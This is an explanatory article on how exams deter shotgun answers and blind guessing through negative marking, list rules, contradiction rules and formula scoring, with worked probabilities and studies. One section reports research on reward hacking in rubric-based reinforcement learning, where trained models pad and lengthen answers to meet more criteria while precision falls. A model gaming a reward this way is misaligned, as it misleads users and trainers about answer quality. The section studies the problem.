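# Negative marking, list rules and contradiction rules: how exams deter shotgun answers, and what carries over to rubric rewards

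## What is a shotgun answer, and why does counting correct items reward it?

A shotgun answer is an exam response that includes answers the candidate doesn't believe, in the hope that some will earn credit. A candidate may tick a box at random, list six items when the question asks for two, or write both a claim and its opposite. Whether this raises the candidate's score depends on how the examiner marks answers, which educators have debated since at least the 1920s. The same problem has recently come up in AI, where developers train some language models using checklists that give credit for each item.

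Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, defines marking as giving students credit according to a mark scheme, the written instructions on what earns credit. Each creditworthy idea in the scheme is a marking point. The simplest way to use marking points is count-only marking, which gives one mark for each correct item up to a maximum and deducts nothing for wrong or surplus items. NCFE's *Level 1/2 Technical Award in Graphic Design* (2025), a mark scheme from an English vocational exam board, contains an example. One question requires two ways in which line can create expression. The scheme lists six acceptable answers, including colour, spacing and line thickness, and examiners award one mark for each "up to a maximum of two marks". Taken alone, that instruction gives an examiner no reason to withhold a mark from someone who writes down ten ideas and gets two of them right.

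The question "Name two planets", worth 2 marks, illustrates the flaw. A candidate with no clear idea what a planet is might write down every celestial body that comes to mind: the Sun, the Moon, Sirius, Mars, Halley's Comet, Neptune. A marker who only counts correct items finds Mars and Neptune and gives full marks. A candidate who writes just "Mars, Neptune" gets the same 2 marks, though only the second candidate has shown any ability to tell planets from other things. AQA, another English exam board, does not mark by counting alone, and its booklet on science marking, *Marking and improving student outcomes in AO2-focused questions* (2019), uses this question to illustrate how examiners should handle surplus answers.

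### Guesses, surplus items and contradictions

Candidates usually cannot list several answers to a multiple-choice question. OCR, a third English board, instructs examiners in *Mark scheme June 2025 Y101 01* (2025) to give no marks when a candidate picks two options on a single-answer question, since nobody can tell which one came first. AQA similarly advises candidates in *Exploring common misunderstandings in GCSE Science* (2023) that too many ticks rule out full marks. A candidate who believes none of the options can still guess blindly by ticking one.

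Marking a multiple-choice test by counting only correct answers is called number-right scoring, and it rewards blind guesses. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* (Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow, 2023), a review of 258 sources, reports that an examinee with no knowledge scores 20% on average when each item has five options and 50% when it has two. The gain from guessing is largest for those who know least. *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods* (Pink, Meisel and colleagues, 2026) models a candidate who knows the answer to a five-option item with probability k and otherwise guesses at random, so the chance of a correct answer is k + (1 − k)/5. Someone who knows half the answers can therefore expect to score 60%, a gain of 10 percentage points, while someone who knows 90% gains only 2.

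On written questions, a candidate can put down several guesses and leave the marker to pick out the good ones. Candidates ask about this openly on OpenTuition, a forum for accountancy students. In *Giving too many answers in a question*, miketye (2013) asked whether a wrong fifth method on a four-mark question would lose marks, or whether the examiner would see it as "fishing". Three years later another user, amcphail, asked about giving more than the six control deficiencies that an audit question called for. Ken Garrett, a tutor on the site, replied that a marker who gets nine points, two of them wrong, should read them all and find six correct ones, though the extra reading might irritate the marker. This is one tutor's view, not an official instruction to markers, but it describes count-only marking. OCR is less relaxed, and states in *Mark scheme June 2025 H156 01* (2025) that it assumes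 a candidate who gives extra answers is trying to "hedge their bets".

Contradictory statements are the purest version. Take a one-mark question on whether a drug raises or lowers blood pressure, and a candidate who has no idea. A single guess earns half a mark on average. A candidate who writes both "it raises blood pressure" and "it lowers blood pressure" is certain of the mark under count-only marking, because one of the two must be right. Two unrelated answers, each with a 50% chance, would earn the mark only 75% of the time, since both could fail together. A contradictory pair cannot fail together, provided that the two statements really cover all the possibilities. (If the drug might have no effect on blood pressure, the candidate needs a third statement.)

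### What a longer list earns

We can compare these strategies by expected score, the average mark a response would earn over many repetitions. It equals the sum of each possible mark multiplied by its probability.

Take a question worth 2 marks and a candidate with four possible answers in mind. Each has a 40% chance of being right, independently of the others. This is a case of partial knowledge, which means knowing enough to rule out some options but not enough to be sure of the right one. If the candidate lists two of the four, as the question asks, the expected score is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 marks. If the candidate lists all four, the number of right answers follows a binomial distribution, and the cap of 2 marks applies whenever two or more are right:

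| Right answers among the four | Probability | Marks | Probability × marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6⁴ = 0.1296 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 × 0.4 × 0.6³ = 0.3456 | 1 | 0.3456 |
| 2 | 6 × 0.4² × 0.6² = 0.3456 | 2 | 0.6912 |
| 3 | 4 × 0.4³ × 0.6 = 0.1536 | 2 | 0.3072 |
| 4 | 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 | 2 | 0.0512 |

The last column adds up to 1.3952, or about 1.40 marks. The candidate has raised the expected score by roughly three quarters without knowing anything more. The chance of full marks rises from 16% to 52%.

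The expected gain from each further answer is its chance of being right multiplied by the chance that the list has not yet reached the cap. Here the third answer adds 0.4 × 0.84 = 0.336 marks and the fourth adds 0.4 × 0.648 = 0.259. The gains shrink but cannot be negative, so another answer never lowers the expected score, and the candidate is limited only by time and paper. Enough poor guesses can even beat a few better ones. Twenty independent answers with a 5% chance each have an expected score of about 0.91, compared with 0.8 for an honest candidate who gives two answers with a 40% chance each.

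The size of the long list's advantage in this example depends largely on the answers being independent. If one misunderstanding lay behind all four, so that they were right or wrong together, the long list would earn 2 marks 40% of the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 0.8, which is no better than the short list. Real answers usually fall somewhere between these two cases. Contradictory answers help the long list even more than independent ones, because if one is wrong, another must be right. But under count-only marking, the longer list never does worse.

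Shotgun answers mostly harm validity, which in Ofqual's account concerns whether results accurately measure what students know and can do. The candidate who gives four answers, each 40% likely to be right, averages the same 1.40 marks as a candidate who gives two answers and is 70% sure of each, so the mark no longer separates them. Reliability is how consistently a test or marker would give the same result again, and *Parallel universes and parallel measures* (2013), a summary of research on test results, treats it as a matter of degree. Shotgun answers may not reduce reliability at all, because the list of every celestial body earns 2 marks each time, even though that result doesn't measure what the candidate knows. Blind guessing in multiple choice harms both validity and reliability. On a test of 20 five-option items, a candidate with no knowledge gets 4 right on average, with a standard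 deviation of about 1.8, so a score of 2 on one day and 6 on another would be unremarkable.

### The same count in the training of language models

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring its responses and making high-scoring responses more likely. In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with a key. An open-ended medical question has no such key, so developers use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for that question, and a second language model, the judge model, decides which criteria the response meets. The rubric reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics of 7 to 20 items, with a weight of 1.0 for an essential item, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one. On a rubric with one item of each kind, a response that meets the essential and optional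 items gets 1.3/2.0 = 0.65. During training, the model wrote 16 responses to each question, the judge model scored them, and the training algorithm reinforced those that scored above the group's average. Each criterion therefore works like a marking point, and the reward is a weighted count of the criteria met. A sentence that happens to meet a criterion raises the reward, and a needless or false sentence does not lower it unless a criterion covers that fault.

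Few rubric criteria check for errors or unwanted content. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, sorted 12,956 rubric items by what the judge model has to check. Items that reward the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight, and items that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. The weighted sum has another weakness, which it shares with exams that offer easy marks. A response that misses a critical criterion can win the lost reward back on easier ones, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out.

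Training on such a reward has roughly the effect the planets example suggests. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical questions. The weighted share of criteria that its responses met rose from 22.6% to 35.7%, but the share of their sentences that were both necessary and factually correct fell from 46.6% to 25.5%, and the responses became nearly four times as long. When a stronger model compared responses without the rubric, it preferred the trained model to the untrained version only 3.1% of the time. Mahmoud and colleagues had found a similar split in a medical run with a more accurate judge model. Evaluators who used the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but evaluators without it preferred the original on 78.4%.

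These evaluators were language models, so the win rates do not directly measure what patients or doctors would prefer. The precision figure that Ryu and colleagues report mixes two faults, since a sentence may be false or merely superfluous, and padding with true statements is not quite the same as guessing. The model need not intend to hedge. It does not see the rubric while it writes, but training reinforces whichever responses cover more of it.

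### How exams responded

Exam boards developed three remedies: charging for errors, limiting how many answers count, and cancelling credit that the candidate contradicts.

In multiple-choice exams, the penalty is negative marking, which deducts marks for wrong answers but not for omissions. Formula scoring sets the deduction so that a blind guess earns zero on average. Kanzow and colleagues counted 21 scoring methods for single-answer items, with credit per item between −3 and +1. Written papers can use a cancelling list rule. If a student gives more answers than the question asks for, each wrong answer cancels the credit for a right one. AQA's *Mark Scheme* (2025) for A-level Chemistry still uses this rule.

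Other examiners don't deduct marks for wrong answers but limit how many answers they mark. In Canada, under the Royal College's *Thoracic surgery exam format*, a candidate who gives five answers to a question that asks for three can get marks only for the first three, and loses none for wrong answers. This is a first-n rule, where n is the number of answers the question asks for. Under this rule, the candidate who gives four answers, each with a 40% chance of being correct, would again expect 0.8 marks, because the third and fourth answers would no longer count.

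A contradiction rule withholds credit for a correct statement when the same response contradicts it. OCR's examiners apply this rule, so the candidate who wrote that the drug both raises and lowers blood pressure gets zero instead of the mark they would otherwise be sure of. They would have done better to guess one answer.

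## How large must a penalty be to make guessing worthless?

Formula scoring starts from a simple picture of the candidate, who either knows the answer to a question or picks at random among its k options. (From here on, k stands for the number of options.) On average, one random pick in k is right and the other k − 1 are wrong. So for every k − 1 wrong answers on a paper, we should expect one right answer that came from luck. An examiner who sees W wrong answers can therefore estimate the number of lucky ones as W/(k − 1) and subtract it from R, the number of right answers:

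S = R − W/(k − 1)

In *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, a teaching text from an American association for educational measurement, Frary (1988) gives the example of a candidate who answers 25 questions right and 12 wrong, and omits 13, on a test of 50 five-option questions. If the wrong answers were blind guesses, the candidate probably guessed 15 times and got 3 right, so the score is 25 − 12/4 = 22. A candidate who knows nothing and guesses at all 40 questions of a four-option test can expect 10 right answers and 30 wrong ones, for a score of 10 − 30/3 = 0. If the number of options varies within a test, the examiner sets the deduction for a wrong answer separately for each question, at a third of a mark for four options and a whole mark for true or false.

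The earliest sources that Kanzow and colleagues found for this idea date from the 1920s. McCall described the two-option version, right answers minus wrong answers, in 1920, and Holzinger gave the general formula in 1924. According to Frary, many educators at the time considered marks from guessing ill gotten and noticed that multiple-choice scores were higher than scores on comparable short-answer tests. The deduction lowered the scores and became known as the "correction for guessing". Some sources described smaller deductions for two-option questions, where the formula requires a full mark. Brinkley and Asker each described a deduction of half a mark in 1924, and Paterson and Langlie described one of a third of a mark in 1925.

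### The confidence at which answering pays

We can work out what any of these deductions does to a candidate's decision. Suppose a right answer earns 1 mark, a wrong answer costs c marks and an omission earns nothing. A candidate whose answer has probability p of being right has an expected score of p − c(1 − p). Answering beats omitting when that is greater than zero:

p − c + cp > 0, so p(1 + c) > c, so p > c/(1 + c)

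The right-hand side is the break-even confidence, which depends only on the penalty. The number of options, k, matters because a blind guess has a 1/k chance of being right. Formula scoring sets the penalty c at 1/(k − 1), which makes the break-even confidence exactly 1/k, so a blind guesser neither gains nor loses on average by answering.

Kanzow and colleagues' collection of scoring methods includes all the penalties in this table, but the two largest appear there only for two-option questions.

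| Penalty c | Break-even confidence | Average from a blind guess, five options | Average from a blind guess, two options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.20 | +0.50 |
| 1/8 | 11.1% | +0.10 | +0.44 |
| 1/4 | 20% | 0 | +0.38 |
| 1/3 | 25% | −0.07 | +0.33 |
| 1/2 | 33.3% | −0.20 | +0.25 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.60 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 60% | −1.00 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.20 | −1.00 |

A penalty of half a mark is harsh on a five-option question and lenient on a true-or-false one, where a blind guess still gains a quarter of a mark on average. An examiner can also choose a confidence threshold t and set the penalty at c = t/(1 − t). Requiring candidates to be 90% sure on a one-mark question means deducting 9 marks for each wrong answer. Penalties above the formula-scoring level remove the gain from blind guessing, but they also make some answers based on partial knowledge lose marks on average. With a one-mark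 penalty on a five-option question, a candidate who has correctly ruled out two options but can't choose among the other three should leave the question blank.

### Blind guesses and educated ones

On a five-option question with a quarter-mark penalty, a blind guess is right one time in five, so its expected score is 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.

If the candidate can rule out two of the options, the chance of picking the right one rises to a third, and the expected score becomes 1/3 − 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6 of a mark. Over 24 such questions, the candidate would expect to get 8 right and 16 wrong, for a net gain of 4 marks. Ruling out just one option gives an expected score of 1/16 of a mark per question. The candidate doesn't need to be certain about the rejected options. If there is a probability q that the right answer is among the three that remain, a random pick from those three is right with probability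 q/3, which exceeds the 20% threshold when q is above 60%.

Frary reports that for years examiners told candidates not to guess when unsure. Frederick Davis, a psychometrician, pointed out in 1967 that candidates who ignored this instruction were likely to outscore equally able candidates who obeyed it. He proposed telling candidates to answer when they could eliminate an option or had a hunch, and to omit a question only when they would be guessing wildly among all the choices. By 1988 nearly all instructions for formula-scored tests encouraged candidates to guess once they could eliminate a wrong option.

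Some very large exams use a penalty that is too small to make blind guessing worthless. NEET (UG), the entrance test for undergraduate medical courses in India, has 180 compulsory questions with four options each. Under the National Testing Agency's rules (NTA, 2026), a right answer earns 4 marks, a wrong answer loses 1 and an unanswered question scores 0. A blind guess therefore earns 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 marks on average. Guessing breaks even at 20% confidence, but a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time. To reduce the average gain to zero, the agency would have to deduct 1⅓ marks for each wrong answer, or keep the 1-mark deduction and offer five options.

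A blind guess is worth a quarter of a mark on average, so guessing blindly on the whole paper would yield an average of 45 marks out of 720. A guess is worth two thirds of a mark after ruling out one option, and 1.5 marks after ruling out two. The agency's rule for faulty questions also slightly favours answering, because if every option turns out to be correct, only candidates who attempted the question get the 4 marks. The agency kept the same scheme for the re-exam of 21 June 2026 (NDTV, 2026).

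The same +4 and −1 apply in JEE Main, an Indian entrance test for engineering, and Careers360's *JEE Main 2027 Marking Scheme Explained by NTA* (2026) lists them for the 2027 exam. In the 2026 exam, according to NDTV, they also applied to questions that ask for a whole number instead of offering options. A blind guess on such a question has almost no chance of being right and loses nearly a full mark on average. But a candidate who has narrowed the answer to four equally plausible numbers has a 25% chance with any one of them and should still answer.

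### Paying for omissions

An examiner can get the same ranking without deducting anything by awarding 1/k of a mark for each omission, which is the average mark for a blind guess under number-right scoring. Kanzow and colleagues trace this method to Lindquist in 1951. If O is the number of omissions, the score is R + O/k.

To see that the two methods agree, let N be the number of questions, so that O = N − R − W. Then:

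R + O/k = R + (N − R − W)/k = N/k + ((k − 1)/k) × (R − W/(k − 1))

The last bracket is the formula score. The new score is the formula score multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant, and both are the same for every candidate, so the two methods rank candidates in the same order. The candidate in Frary's example, with 25 right, 12 wrong and 13 omitted, scores 22 under formula scoring and 25 + 13/5 = 27.6 when each omission earns a fifth of a mark. A candidate with 24 right, 4 wrong and 22 omitted scores 23 and 28.4. The second candidate comes out ahead under both methods, though number-right scoring would put the first ahead by 25 to 24. The examiner only has to convert the pass mark, since a blank paper now earns 10 marks out of 50, and a formula-score pass mark of 25 becomes 30.

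The break-even confidence is also the same, at 1/k, but candidates may see the two choices differently. Under formula scoring, omitting a five-option question leaves the total unchanged and a wrong answer deducts a quarter of a mark. If omissions earn credit instead, omitting the question adds a fifth of a mark and a wrong answer adds nothing. People often dislike a loss more than they value an equal gain, so candidates might omit more under the deduction. But the certain fifth of a mark could also tempt them to omit, so we can't tell from the arithmetic which method would produce more omissions. Frary reports surveys showing that some candidates think random guessing is likely to lower a formula score, when on average it has no effect. The two methods rank any given set of answer sheets identically, but the answer sheets will differ if candidates omit different questions under each method.

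Omission credit can also raise the threshold a lot. If an omission earns d marks, the break-even confidence becomes (c + d)/(1 + c). The review by Kanzow and colleagues includes a method that Staffelbach described in 1930 for two-option questions, which gives 1 mark for a right answer, 0.7 for an omission and −1 for a wrong answer. A candidate would need to be more than 85% sure for answering to be worthwhile.

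### Lord's objection and his weaker assumption

The derivation of formula scoring assumed that candidates either know an answer or guess at random. *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions*, an early review from the Educational Testing Service in the United States, listed several things that undermine this assumption, including partial knowledge, a preference for options in certain positions, and differences in willingness to gamble. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called the assumption "usually totally implausible".

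The formula can overestimate or underestimate how many answers a candidate knows. Suppose a candidate doesn't know the answer to any of 15 four-option questions but can rule out one option on each. By guessing among the remaining options, they can expect to get 5 right and 10 wrong, for a formula score of 5 − 10/3 = 1⅔, even though they know none of the answers. Another candidate might be sure of a false answer on each of 12 five-option questions. The examiner deducts 3 marks for lucky guesses that this candidate never made. Frary therefore considers "correction for guessing" a severe misnomer, because the result is not the score the candidate would have earned had guessing been impossible.

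According to the dissertation *A test of Frederic Lord's premise relative to formula scoring* (1988), Lord's replacement assumption is that, under formula-scoring instructions, candidates omit only questions on which they would have guessed completely at random under number-right scoring. Their other answers can come from any mixture of full knowledge, partial knowledge and misunderstanding.

A short calculation shows what follows from this. Let a candidate omit O questions under formula scoring. Under number-right scoring they give the same answers to the rest and guess blindly at those O, getting G of them right, so their number-right score is R + G. If we rescale that total by multiplying it by k/(k − 1) and subtracting N/(k − 1), we get:

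formula score + (kG − O)/(k − 1)

Blind guessing makes G equal to O/k on average, so the extra term averages zero. The two scoring methods therefore measure the same thing, but number-right scoring adds random noise with variance O/(k − 1). For a candidate who would omit 20 five-option questions, the noise has a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.2 marks.

This is a better argument for formula scoring than the original one, because it doesn't require the examiner to know how many right answers came from luck. If the assumption holds, the formula score is more reliable than the number-right score whenever candidates omit anything. But if nobody omits anything, there is no noise to remove, and formula scores rank candidates exactly as number-right scores do.

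How much the noise matters depends on how one measures it. An earlier theoretical paper, *Formula Scoring and Validity* (Lord, 1962), generally found that abandoning formula scoring would cause only a small drop in validity when measured as a correlation, but not necessarily a small one when measured as the number of questions an examiner could save.

The weak point in Lord's assumption is the word "only". His argument largely survives if candidates answer more often than the instructions advise, because their extra blind guesses add noise to their scores but no bias. Candidates who omit questions they partly know are a more serious problem. Each time they leave a five-option question blank after correctly ruling out two options, they lose an average of 1/6 of a mark, and their score falls below what their knowledge would have earned. Lord called for experiments on how candidates behave,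 since his argument could not establish that.

### Why a blind guesser can still get lucky

Formula scoring makes a blind guess worth zero on average, but most people who guess throughout will not score exactly zero. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early manual on testing job applicants, made this point about right-minus-wrong scoring, while noting that zero is still the most likely single score.

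In the earlier case, a candidate who guesses blindly on 20 five-option questions gets 4 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.2 × 0.8), about 1.8. With a quarter-mark penalty for each wrong answer, each extra right answer raises the score by 1.25 marks, because the candidate gains a mark and avoids losing a quarter. The total therefore has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 2.2 marks.

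| Right guesses out of 20 | Effect on score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | −5 or −3.75 | 6.9% |
| 2 | −2.5 | 13.7% |
| 3 | −1.25 | 20.5% |
| 4 | 0 | 21.8% |
| 5 | +1.25 | 17.5% |
| 6 | +2.5 | 10.9% |
| 7 | +3.75 | 5.5% |
| 8 or more | +5 or more | 3.2% |

About one guesser in five gains 2.5 marks or more, and about one in five loses at least that much. Without the penalty, the standard deviation would have been 1.8 marks, so the penalty slightly widens the spread in raw marks. It doesn't change how guessers rank against each other, because it multiplies all the gaps between their scores by 1.25. Formula scoring reduces the role of luck only when it persuades people to stop guessing. Frary notes that among lucky candidates, the bold ones who ignore the instructions gain more than those who comply.

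A longer test, which the employment manual recommended, reduces the effect of lucky guessing. Under formula scoring, guessing at m five-option questions gives a standard deviation of √m/2 marks, which grows more slowly than the number of questions. It is 11% of the available marks on a 20-question test and under 6% on an 80-question test.

Luck also matters because the break-even rule assumes that candidates want the highest average score, and many just want to pass. Suppose the pass mark is 12 on a test of 30 five-option questions, with a quarter mark off for each wrong answer. A candidate who knows 10 answers and has no idea about the other 20 will certainly fail if they leave those blank. If they guess all 20, they need at least 6 right, which happens about 20% of the time. A candidate who knows 12 answers can pass without guessing, so guessing blindly at the other 18 would only put that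 pass at risk. To deter the first candidate, the penalty would have to make passing by luck very unlikely. With a full mark off for each wrong answer, they would need at least 11 of the 20 guesses right, which happens about once in 1,800 attempts. But that penalty also raises the break-even confidence to 50%, so candidates with useful partial knowledge would have to leave many more questions blank.

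## Did negative marking make exam scores more accurate?

Lord's case for formula scoring depends on whether candidates skip only questions on which they would be guessing blindly, or also questions they partly know. Researchers have tested this and measured how the penalty affects reliability and validity. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores, from 0 to 1, that comes from lasting differences between candidates rather than from chance. Researchers often check validity by measuring how closely the scores match another measure of the same ability, such as later grades.

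### What the reviews concluded

Paul Freeman reviewed the early experiments in his 1952 *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions* and could draw no broad generalization from them. He called the effect on validity of telling candidates to guess or not to guess "indeterminate". He also thought that the best penalty for a given test might differ from the one in the formula. To find it, an examiner would have to work out statistically how much weight to give right answers, wrong answers and sometimes omissions, which Freeman feared would be too cumbersome in practice.

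By 1973, computers had revived interest in more elaborate ways of weighting answers. According to Frary, Diamond and Evans's review from that year, *The Correction for Guessing*, described a wide range of seemingly contradictory results and pointed out flaws in how researchers had obtained them.

Frary concluded in 1988 that the benefits and harms of formula scoring had generally been minimal. He suggested two reasons. If few candidates are totally ignorant about many of the questions, there is little blind guessing to prevent. And if candidates guess blindly despite the instructions, formula scores will be about as good as number-right scores. He therefore thought formula scoring unsuitable for most classroom tests and professional licensing exams, where candidates should know something about nearly every question. He saw a better case for it in tests so rushed that many candidates would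 otherwise fill in the last questions at random, and in very difficult tests with a low pass mark, such as some entrance exams.

Lesage, Valcke and Sabbe reviewed scoring methods in higher education in 2013 and found that neither number-right scoring nor negative marking met expectations. The University of Antwerp, which cites their review in its advice on guessing, argues that improving other aspects of an exam could often do more for reliability and validity than correcting for guessing. It also cites their research for the claim that a higher pass mark compensates for guessing as effectively as negative marking.

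That claim is exactly true when every candidate answers every question. Suppose a test has N five-option questions and the pass mark is half the maximum under formula scoring. A candidate with R right answers has N − R wrong ones, so they pass if R − (N − R)/4 is at least N/2, which simplifies to R ≥ 0.6N. An examiner who drops the penalty and raises the pass mark from 50% to 60% would pass the same people. A penalty can improve on the higher pass mark only by changing which questions candidates answer.

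In a 2023 review, Kanzow and colleagues recommended giving one mark for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an omission. They argued that under right-minus-wrong scoring, the decision to answer depends partly on personality, such as a taste for risk, which makes it questionable whether the score measures knowledge. They also warned that courts in some countries, such as Germany, may not accept deductions. Their recommendation rests more on argument than on evidence about accuracy, because they did not pool measurements of reliability and their calculations were based on candidates answering every question, which excludes the main way a penalty could help, by discouraging guesses.

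### Do candidates omit only blind guesses?

Experiments on this gave conflicting results. In 1977, Cross and Frary gave the same candidates both sets of instructions and found that the candidates did better than chance on questions they had omitted under formula scoring. In the same year, Rowley and Traub reported that candidates could beat chance even on questions they believed they knew nothing about. They pointed out that if even a few candidates underestimate their knowledge, formula scoring unfairly disadvantages them, and the test partly measures something other than knowledge.

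Angoff and Schrader (1981), in *A Study of Alternative Methods for Equating Rights Scores to Formula Scores*, investigated whether an exam could switch from formula scoring to number-right scoring without changing the meaning of its score scale. In 1984 they compared large, equivalent groups of candidates under the two methods and saw no reason to think that candidates would have beaten chance on the questions they omitted. Two years later, Albanese reanalysed their results and estimated that, in one phase of the study, candidates would have beaten chance on those questions. He also raised concerns about the use of volunteers and about whether the experimental conditions had contaminated each other. Frary, who summarises these studies in his bibliography, considered it certain that inappropriate omissions harm some examinees but found conflicting evidence on how many.

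Part of the disagreement may arise because the effect is small. If candidates would get 25% of their omitted five-option questions right, instead of the 20% expected from blind guessing, each omission lowers their expected score by 0.25 − 0.75/4 = 0.0625 marks. Ten omissions would lower it by about 0.6 of a mark. An experiment could easily miss a loss that small, but the loss could still decide whether a borderline candidate passes.

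### An experiment with "don't know"

Muijtjens and colleagues (1999), in *The effect of a 'don't know' option on test scores*, measured the gain in reliability and the disadvantage to cautious students in the same exams. Medical students at Maastricht University took true-or-false tests at the end of a second-year module and a third-year module. They first answered each item with "true", "false" or "don't know", then went back and replaced every "don't know" with "true" or "false".

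The first set of answers gave a formula score, which on two-option questions is right answers minus wrong answers. The second set had no omissions, so it gave the score each student would have earned by answering everything. The design compares each student with themselves on the same questions, so differences in ability between two groups could not explain the results. But students may think differently about a question when they return to it than they would in an ordinary number-right exam.

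The formula scores were more reliable than the number-right scores, at 0.72 against 0.66 in the second-year test and 0.74 against 0.66 in the third-year test. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a number-right test would need F(1 − N)/(N(1 − F)) times as many questions to be as reliable, where F is the reliability under formula scoring and N is the reliability under number-right scoring. This assumes that the extra questions would resemble the existing ones.

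| Test | Formula scoring | Number-right scoring | Extra questions needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second year, all items | 0.72 | 0.66 | 32% |
| Second year, core items | 0.81 | 0.77 | 27% |
| Third year, all items | 0.74 | 0.66 | 47% |
| Third year, core items | 0.75 | 0.70 | 29% |

On "core items", the questions closest to the central content of the module, the gap between the two methods narrowed from 0.06 to 0.04 in the second-year test and from 0.08 to 0.05 in the third-year test. This is probably because students knew more of the core material, so they would have chosen "don't know" less often, leaving fewer blind guesses for formula scoring to remove.

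The University of Antwerp advises that other improvements may matter more than the scoring rule. Choosing better questions, by keeping only the core items, helped more than formula scoring in one test and less in the other. In the second-year test, restricting the exam to core items raised the reliability of number-right scores by 0.11, nearly twice the gain from formula scoring on the full test. In the third-year test, it raised reliability by only 0.04, half the gain from formula scoring.

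Formula scoring disadvantaged students who were reluctant to guess. When they replaced their "don't know" answers, they beat random guessing by 4.5 percentage points in the second-year test and 5.9 in the third-year test, so they were right about 55% of the time on questions they had said they couldn't answer. A student who would be right 54.5% of the time and wrong 45.5% of the time loses an average of 0.09 marks with each "don't know".

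Across all students, scores were 2.5 percentage points lower under formula scoring in the second-year test and 3.4 points lower in the third-year test. The standard deviation of the scores was 11 points, so the average student lost a quarter to a third of a standard deviation. These losses imply that the average student chose "don't know" on a little over a quarter of the items. At 0.09 marks per "don't know", a second-year student who chose it on half of the items would lose 4.5 percentage points, while one who never chose it would lose nothing. An examiner could correct for an equal loss by adjusting the pass mark, but that wouldn't correct for these differences between students.

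Muijtjens and colleagues concluded that examiners must weigh the lower bias of number-right scoring against the higher reliability of formula scoring, and should also consider educational factors.

### How reliability can rise without validity

A test can become more reliable by consistently measuring the wrong thing. If cautious students tend to leave questions blank on every exam, caution lowers their scores each time. This lasting difference between students can raise the reliability coefficient, just as a lasting difference in knowledge can.

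Suppose, using made-up numbers, that number-right scores have a variance of 100 units, with 66 from knowledge and 34 from luck, so their reliability is 0.66. Suppose also that formula scoring removes 6 units of luck but adds 6 units from stable differences in caution that are unrelated to knowledge. Reliability rises to (66 + 6)/100 = 0.72, the figure from the second-year test. But knowledge still accounts for 66 of the 100 units, so the correlation between scores and knowledge stays at √0.66, or about 0.81. If caution instead added 10 units and luck fell to 30, reliability would still be about 0.72, but the correlation with knowledge would drop to 0.79.

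Caution probably doesn't explain the whole gain in reliability at Maastricht, though. To contribute 6% of the variance in second-year scores, it would have to shift them by a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points. At 0.09 marks per "don't know", students' use of that option would have to vary by a standard deviation of 30 percentage points for reasons unrelated to knowledge, which seems too much when they used it on just over a quarter of the items on average. Caution could have a larger effect than this estimate if students also differ in how much they know about the questions they skip. Still, much of the extra reliability was probably a real reduction in luck.

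In 1982, Frary simulated six ways of answering and scoring multiple-choice tests and found no discernible advantage in reliability or validity for formula scoring. He could check validity directly because he set each simulated candidate's true ability. The simulated tests were moderately difficult and gave candidates enough time, so this result doesn't cover the rushed or very hard tests for which he thought formula scoring might be useful.

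In a later economic model, number-right and formula scoring also estimated ability with similar errors, according to a Paris School of Economics summary of the working paper *Efficient Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*. Formula scoring reduces the error from guessing by encouraging omissions. Number-right scoring encourages candidates to answer, which was efficient in the simulations only on tests with more than about 80 questions. The most efficient scoring rule in the model gave omissions a different mark than either method does. Number-right or formula scoring would need 30% more questions on average to match its accuracy.

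### Why the Advanced Placement exams and the SAT dropped the penalty

The College Board, the American organisation that runs the SAT and the Advanced Placement (AP) exams, used formula scoring for decades and then abandoned it in two steps. AP exams test high-school students on university-level courses. Under the old rules, students lost a quarter of a point for a wrong answer on a five-option question and a third of a point on a four-option one, according to a leaked memo reported by College Explorations (2010).

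The College Board announced the change to number-right scoring on 16 August 2010, and it took effect with the May 2011 exams. The College Board (2010) issued a replacement scoring worksheet for a 2007 English exam released for practice, because the printed one still included the deduction.

The College Board did not claim that the new AP scores would be more accurate. In a notice that a Californian school reposted as *Changes In Advanced Placement Exams Announced*, it described both scoring methods as valid and gave an administrative reason for the change. AP had expanded and needed more versions of each exam for use around the world, and number-right scoring would simplify making those versions comparable in difficulty. A College Board representative gave Nicholson (2010) the same explanation in *College Board changes scoring of AP exams*.

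In the notice, the College Board also promised that the exams would become neither easier nor harder. Removing a deduction raises the raw score of anyone who gets a question wrong, but AP reports results as grades from 1 to 5. The College Board sets the number of points needed for each grade by looking at how well college students do on the questions, so it could raise those requirements as raw scores rose.

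The SAT, a university entrance test, also dropped its deduction for wrong answers a few years later. *College Board Details New SAT Redesign With Release of Test Specs* (Adams, 2014) describes the draft specifications, published on 16 April 2014, for a new version due in spring 2016. The old test had five options per multiple-choice question and a correction for guessing, which with five options means deducting a quarter of a point per wrong answer. The new one had four options and no deduction, which raised the average gain from a blind guess from zero to a quarter of a point.

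*The Redesigned SAT* explains that the College Board removed the penalty for wrong answers so that students could give their best answer to every question without fear, and use their time efficiently. The College Board also wanted to remove test-taking strategies that were "irrelevant to the achievement constructs being measured". This last reason concerns validity, since skill in deciding when to omit a question could affect a student's score without showing a university how well they read or do mathematics. Frary was also concerned about time, because some candidates agonise over whether they know enough to guess and then fail to reach the last questions.

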